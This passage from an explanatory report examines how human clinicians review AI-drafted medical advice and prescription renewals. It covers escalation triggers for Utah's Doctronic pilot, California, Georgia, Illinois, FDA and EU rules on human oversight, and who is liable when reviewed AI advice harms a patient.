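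Before a service reduces review, it should decide what would make it increase review again. Otherwise, it will make that decision after a bad result, with the cost of more review in mind. Utah can change or cancel Doctronic's pilot at any time, but the agreement doesn't specify any result that would automatically bring back full review. The table gives an example for a service that checks 100 random renewals a month. The thresholds are invented, and each service would have to choose its own.

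| Trigger | Response |
|---|---|
| A wrong renewal may have seriously harmed a patient | Review every renewal of that class of drug before release, starting the same day |
| Auditors find one serious error in the monthly sample | Do the same for that class of drug until they know the cause |
| Auditors find two or more serious errors in the monthly sample | Review every renewal before release |
| Reviewers catch fewer than 40 of 50 seeded errors | Stop any further reduction in review, and have a second clinician recheck recent approvals |
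| The company changes the model, its instructions or the drug list | Review all affected renewals before release, and restart the count of clean cases |
| Auditors don't finish the monthly sample | Release no more renewals without review until they do |

One error should prompt a smaller response than two because it is much more likely to occur by chance. If the service accepts a serious error rate of 0.3%, a monthly sample of 100 will contain at least one error in about 26% of months, even when nothing has changed, but two or more in only about 4%. If the rate rises to 2%, the chance of two or more is about 60% each month. Restoring full review after a single error would cause a false alarm about every four months, while waiting for two would sometimes delay the response by a month or more. Reviewing one class of drug in the meantime is a compromise that adds little work.

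These triggers can also discourage honesty. If a single serious error costs the company money, its auditors have a reason to call it moderate. An outside clinician should therefore rate the severity, and the regulator should receive the results at the same time as the company. *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators* (Stevens, 2026) reports that Utah has brought in outside evaluators along with its newest pilots.

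A service also needs enough doctors to restore full review. At three minutes each, 1,000 renewals a month take 50 hours to check, compared with five hours for a sample of 100. If the company has no one to do the other 45 hours, it will have to either release unchecked renewals or let patients run out of medicine. Patients in Utah already have some protection, because pharmacists there can give an emergency supply of a non-controlled medicine that the patient currently takes and the pharmacy has on file. The supply can last 30 days or match the quantity last dispensed, which gives the service some time to find reviewers.

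## Laws that require human review of AI, and who is liable

Doctronic needed a waiver in Utah because the ordinary rules require a licensed person to renew prescriptions. Lawmakers elsewhere are deciding what that person must do when an AI is involved. According to Tanner, state legislators introduced more than 280 AI bills affecting health care in the first half of 2026, and 33 had become law by the end of July. A rule on human review can require only that a licensed person be present, or it can require that the reviewer have enough time, the right information, the authority to change the outcome or a measured rate of catching errors.

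### California

The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 3030* (2024), in force since January 2025, applies when a hospital, clinic or doctor's office uses generative AI to write to patients about their health. Each message must include a notice that AI generated it and instructions for reaching a human. Neither is required if a licensed or certified provider has "read and reviewed" the message. The law doesn't define "read" or "reviewed", or require the reviewer to open the patient's record. It counts anyone licensed under the state's healing arts laws as a provider, so its wording would allow a dentist to review advice about chest pain, though scope-of-practice rules would probably prevent that. The law doesn't cover public chatbots such as ChatGPT.

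At the end of September 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom signed two more health AI bills and vetoed two others. Nonalgorithmic's *California kept clinical judgment in the law* (2026), a blog post by Azra Bihorac, discusses all four decisions.

One of the bills he signed, AB 1979, takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to GovBuddy's *AB 1979* (2026), hospitals and clinics must take "reasonable steps" to ensure that a licensed provider "retains the ability to exercise independent professional judgment" when an AI informs care. The Medical Board of California's *Legislative Analysis* (2026) shows that the April draft was stricter. It would have required clinics to ensure that no clinical decision rested solely on the AI's output, and that a professional actually exercised independent judgement before approving a decision. The California Hospital Association called a duty to "ensure" this unenforceable,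 because the duty fell on the hospital while the judgement belonged to the clinician.

The final wording is easier to obey but weaker, because a nurse who approves every draft in two seconds still has the ability to judge, even if she never uses it. If her employer's quota allows only two seconds per draft, the employer may have failed to take reasonable steps, but a licensing board or court would have to decide that.

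AB 1979 also bars clinics from letting AI independently perform any clinical function that the law reserves for licensed professionals. A California clinic that copied the later phases of Utah's renewal pilot would probably break this rule.

The other new law, SB 503, takes effect the same day and deals mainly with bias. As Reed Smith's *New California Laws Regulate AI Use in Health Care* explains, developers will have to tell clinics how they evaluated a system, what its limitations are and how to monitor it. If the clinic passes this information on, a reviewer could use it to decide which errors to look for.

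Newsom vetoed SB 903, which covered psychotherapy. The text in GovBuddy's *SB 903* (2026) would have required a licensed professional's "review and approval" before an AI could make therapeutic decisions, produce diagnoses or treatment plans, detect emotions, or judge how urgently someone needed therapy. An AI could still have scored a standard questionnaire and sent the result to a professional. The bill did not specify whether the professional had to approve each decision separately, and its list of eligible professionals included trainees and social work interns.

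Newsom objected to how broad the restrictions were, including the requirement for direct approval of routine screening decisions. TechNet, a technology industry group, had warned of "a clinician bottleneck". *California Legislature Moves to Ban Dangerous AI Therapy Bots*, from Senator Steve Padilla's office, reports that nearly a third of Californians live in areas with too few mental health providers. Padilla, who wrote the bill, treated the shortage as a reason people turn to chatbots, but it also limits how many professionals could review the chatbots.

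### Georgia's failed bill and the therapy bans

Georgia's HB 887, a bill that would have required "meaningful review" of medical AI, died in committee (LegiScan, *GA HB887*, 2024). Some lawyers still cite it as law, and an article on JD Supra, a legal news site, reported that the state had enacted it in 2024.

The Georgia bill would have required someone with the authority to override it to review any healthcare decision that resulted from AI. Becker's Hospital Review's *Georgia bill aims to restrict AI in healthcare* quotes the wording, which left the review procedures to a board. Bass, Berry & Sims' *Georgia Bill Proposed to Restrict Use of AI in Healthcare* points out that the bill did not make clear what counts as "meaningful" review. A board could have defined this through time limits or tests of reviewers, but the bill failed before that could happen.

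Other states have restricted AI therapy. Illinois passed its Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act in August 2025, and SB 903 takes its title from that act. Under the Illinois act, a licensed therapist may not let an AI make independent therapeutic decisions, hold therapeutic conversations with clients or detect their emotions. The AI may draft recommendations and treatment plans if the therapist reviews and approves them. Nevada barred companies from offering AI as a provider of mental health care the same year.

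A ban on AI therapeutic conversation avoids the problem of an inattentive reviewer because there is nothing to approve, but it also removes any benefit the conversation might have had. The Illinois rule on treatment plans has the same weakness as AB 3030, because a therapist can approve a plan without examining it.

### The US and EU rules for software

In the United States, whether decision-support software counts as a medical device depends partly on its user. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts software that makes recommendations to health professionals if it meets several conditions. One is that the professional can independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that she doesn't have to rely primarily on the software.

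The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) revised its guidance on this test in January 2026. The guidance recommends that developers explain the software's inputs, logic and validation. Software for urgent decisions generally fails the test, because the professional may not have time to examine the reasons. Since the revision, the FDA no longer intends to regulate software that gives a single recommendation if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. This change seems reasonable, because doctors in the sepsis experiment who saw one recommendation did at least as well as those who saw several.

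The US test thus covers the information professionals have for their review and, indirectly, the time they have for it. But the test is based on what the software lets professionals do, so a developer doesn't have to show that they read the explanations or use them to find errors.

The exemption doesn't cover software that advises patients directly. In an August 2026 discussion paper on generative AI, the FDA proposed to regulate according to risk, with the most attention to tools that take clinical action (Horowitz, *States are writing their own playbook*, 2026). *Who sets the rules of engagement for AI agents?* (Nonalgorithmic, 2026) reports that the FDA also recognised that a chatbot may begin by informing a patient and end by directing them. The comment period closed in October, and the FDA has not yet turned the paper into rules.

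Article 14 of the EU AI Act has the most detailed requirements for oversight. Developers must design a high-risk system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limitations, interpret and override its output, and stop the system. The article names automation bias and requires developers to help overseers stay aware of it. Under Article 26, the organisation using the system must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and support them.

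These rules do not require a person to read every answer. Article 14 requires at least two people to separately verify identifications that certain systems make from faces or other physical features, but it has no such rule for medicine.

EU legislators agreed in May 2026 to postpone the start of the high-risk rules from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for systems that triage emergency patients, and from August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI in medical devices. A general chatbot with no stated medical purpose will usually fall outside both groups.

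| Rule | Status in December 2026 | Time to review | Information for the reviewer | Authority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California AB 3030 | In force | Not specified | The message itself | Not specified |
| California AB 1979 | Starts 1 January 2027 | Perhaps, as a "reasonable step" | Not specified | Must keep the ability to judge independently |
| California SB 903 | Vetoed | Not specified | Not specified | Approval |
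| Georgia HB 887 | Died in committee | Left to a board | Left to a board | Power to override |
| Illinois therapy act | In force | Not specified | Not specified | Approval of recommendations and plans |
| US decision-support test | In force; guidance revised in January 2026 | Software for urgent decisions generally fails | Basis for each recommendation | Must not have to rely primarily on the software |
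| EU AI Act, Article 14 | Starts December 2027 or August 2028 | No minimum | Limitations and help with interpretation | Power to override and stop |

None of the seven laws requires anyone to measure what share of the AI's errors reviewers catch, so a clinic could comply with every rule now in force even if its reviewers missed most of them.

### How an exemption can reward a nominal review

Suppose a California clinic sends patients 1,000 AI-drafted messages a week. If nobody reads them, AB 3030 requires the clinic to label them all. The clinic can drop the labels if a nurse reads and reviews each message, which takes 50 hours a week at three minutes per message. At five seconds per message, it takes less than an hour and a half. If five seconds counts as reading and reviewing, the clinic can drop the labels either way, and the law gives it no reason to pay for the other 48 hours.

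A hurried review can leave more errors uncorrected than no review. Suppose, using invented figures, that 20 of the messages are seriously wrong and the hurried nurse stops two. The other 18 reach patients without a label, and those patients may assume that a clinician wrote them. Without review, all 20 would go out with a label and instructions for reaching a human. If the label prompted three recipients to call the clinic and discover the mistake, 17 errors would remain uncorrected, one fewer than after the hurried review. Nobody knows whether patients respond to labels that often.

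The exemption gives clinics a reason to have someone read the drafts, and patients might soon ignore a label that appeared on every message. A better version would keep the exemption but require clinics to qualify for it, for instance by testing reviewers with errors planted in drafts. Alternatively, the label could stay and name the reviewer.

The federal test for decision-support software creates a similar incentive on a larger scale. A developer whose product qualifies can avoid the FDA's device requirements partly because a professional can check each recommendation. If the professional rarely checks, patients lose the protection of both the FDA's requirements and human review.

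### Who pays when reviewed advice causes harm

A clinician who approves harmful advice is judged by the ordinary malpractice test of whether a reasonably careful colleague would have done the same. The AI's recommendation is not in itself a defence. In 2024, the Federation of State Medical Boards (FSMB), which represents 71 US medical boards, adopted a report that made the physician "ultimately responsible" for the use of AI. Under the report, physicians should be able to justify both following the AI and departing from it, according to a JD Supra article. The report also suggests that a physician who refuses to use a helpful AI may fall short of the standard of care.

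An employer usually shares liability for a clinician's negligence, as in the telephone triage cases. It can also be at fault itself, for example by setting a quota that makes careful review impossible. Patients may find this easier to prove than a nurse's carelessness, because the quota is likely to be in the employer's records.

The developer's liability is less settled. US courts have disagreed about when software counts as a product. This matters because a patient can sometimes recover damages for a defective product without proving negligence. A developer can also argue that the clinician made the final decision. National Nurses United (2026), a nurses' union, complained that developers and the organisations that use their systems can try to shift responsibility onto "a human health care worker in the loop".

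California already prevents developers and users of AI from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. AB 2575, the other bill that Newsom vetoed, would also have stopped a developer or clinic from claiming that a clinician's failure to override the AI was a "superseding cause", an event that breaks the causal link between a defendant's conduct and the injury (GovBuddy, *AB 2575*, 2026).

Suppose an AI's draft doesn't account for a patient's allergy, a nurse approves it, and the resulting injury costs $1 million. If a court accepts that her approval was a superseding cause, the developer owes nothing, and she and her employer face the claim. Under AB 2575, the developer could still have argued about everyone's share of the fault, but a jury could have assigned the developer 60% of that fault.

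The bill would also have prohibited employers from punishing workers solely for overriding the AI or relying on it. According to Nonalgorithmic, Newsom objected that this would make the state's Labor Commissioner decide questions about clinical standards. However, the bill stated that the commissioner need not decide whether a worker had met the standard of care. Newsom did not discuss the rule on superseding cause in his veto message, so his position on it is unknown.

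The EU has gone further than AB 2575 would have. Its new Product Liability Directive treats software as a product and applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. If a defect and a third party's mistake together cause an injury, the mistake does not reduce what the manufacturer owes the patient. The manufacturer may be able to recover part of the money from the third party under national law.

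### Does the reviewer take the blame for the system?

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish described a risk for reviewers. Elish argues that the human nearest to an automated system can take the blame when it fails, which protects the technology and its makers, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. One example is Air France flight 447, which crashed in 2009 after the autopilot disconnected and the pilots lost control. The pilots received much of the blame, although automation had left them with little practice at flying by hand in such conditions.

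Elish's argument fits some medical checkpoints better than others. A nurse who must approve hundreds of drafts a day, without access to the patient, has responsibility but little control. A pharmacist has more control because she can look up the patient's other medicines and refuse to supply a new one. Elish's evidence comes from a few well-known accidents, so it shows how blame can shift, but not how often this happens in medicine.

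In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 such policies and argued that people generally can't provide the oversight they require. The policies therefore create a false sense of security and make it easier for governments to adopt flawed tools. An agency can answer criticism of an algorithm by pointing to the official who has the final say, without fixing the algorithm.

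Whether this applies to health advice depends on how well clinicians can review it. Pharmacists caught most of the wrong pills in the Michigan experiment but often missed dangerous drug combinations in the Chicago Tribune's test. Green's proposal makes sense in either case. Before using an algorithm, an agency would have to show that the algorithm is suitable and that evidence supports the planned form of oversight. For health advice, that evidence would include the share of errors that reviewers catch.

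The best reply to Elish and Green is that a patient needs someone to hold to account. A named, licensed nurse has to explain her decision if the patient complains, and her board can suspend her licence, which a chatbot doesn't have. She usually has insurance or an employer that can pay compensation. If the law stopped requiring a professional's approval without making developers liable, an injured patient could be worse off.

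Accountability gives a reviewer a reason to be careful, but not more time or information. Licensing didn't prevent the pharmacists' mistakes in the Tribune's test. The law could instead hold a clinician responsible for errors she had a fair chance of catching, and hold the employer and developer responsible for the rest. SB 903 included a limited version of this idea, which would have protected professionals from discipline under the bill for faults in an AI tool that they could not control and that their employer required them to use.

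### Stricter review, licences or autonomy

Public Citizen wants a licensed clinician to remain responsible for every prescription and diagnosis. In *State Medical Boards Should Oppose AI-Enabled Prescription Renewal Systems*, Public Citizen and ten other organisations asked the Federation of State Medical Boards to press state boards to oppose these systems until regulators have examined their legality and safety. They want clinics to record what information the AI used, what it recommended and how the clinician responded. They also want technology offices, such as the one that runs Utah's pilot, to defer to medical boards on clinical questions.

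The records would help an injured patient find out what went wrong, but a board would also need cases with known answers to judge the quality of the review. Public Citizen's strongest point is that companies have tested these systems mainly in simulations and internal comparisons, which may not reflect routine renewals.

In May 2026, the Federation of State Medical Boards (FSMB, 2026) set up a group to write recommendations on AI, particularly tools that perform clinical functions with little or no direct supervision by a physician. The 2024 report's rule that the physician is responsible is hard to apply when no physician takes part. The FSMB now wants tighter oversight and accountability for AI tools that diagnose patients or renew prescriptions, according to *Medical boards group calls for tighter oversight, accountability for autonomous clinical AI* (Landi, 2026). The recommendations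 have no legal force unless individual states adopt them.

*Software as a Medical Practitioner* (Bressman et al., 2025) proposes licensing the AI itself, and compares the approval of clinical AI with the way clinicians qualify. The Healthy Technology Act of 2025, a bill in Congress that has not become law, would let an AI prescribe medicines if the FDA had authorised it and the state allowed it. The American Medical Association opposes licensing AI as a physician (*Who can be licensed as a physician?*, AMA), but does not rule out a larger role for AI. According to Bruce (*AMA*, 2026), the association's October framework for AI agents requires them to earn clinical authority through evidence.

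Joshua Sharfstein, a former principal deputy commissioner of the FDA, rejects the comparison with clinicians. In a September 2026 article in *JAMA Health Forum*, he set out six principles for overseeing AI agents. According to Nonalgorithmic, the first two are that an agent is "a technology product sold for profit" and that it can affect more people in a day than any clinician can. If a hypothetical AI gave 100,000 answers a day and 0.2% were seriously wrong, it would make 200 serious errors a day. A doctor with the same error rate who saw 25 patients a day would take 4,000 working days, or about 16 years, to make as many. A licensing board that acts on complaints can limit the damage one doctor does, but it would probably act too late to contain a faulty AI.

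Sharfstein proposes that someone independent check companies' claims, and that clinicians and developers agree on the conditions of use, including which patients an agent serves and how it works with human clinicians. An agent that adjusts blood pressure medicine may be safe when a patient's own doctor recommends it, but riskier when anyone can use it. On this view, regulators should evaluate the checkpoint as part of their review, and the same software may need a different checkpoint in each setting. Bihorac thinks these principles support SB 903, though Sharfstein never mentions the bill.

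Price's long-term plan for medical AI that works with little clinical oversight would put more of the burden on developers. As The Regulatory Review explains, the FDA would require them to test their AI for such use when they seek approval. They would then have to show that the AI is safe without relying on a busy clinician to catch its errors. But if no clinician signs the advice, an injured patient may have only a company to sue. A state that allows autonomous AI should therefore define the developer's liability before it stops requiring human review.
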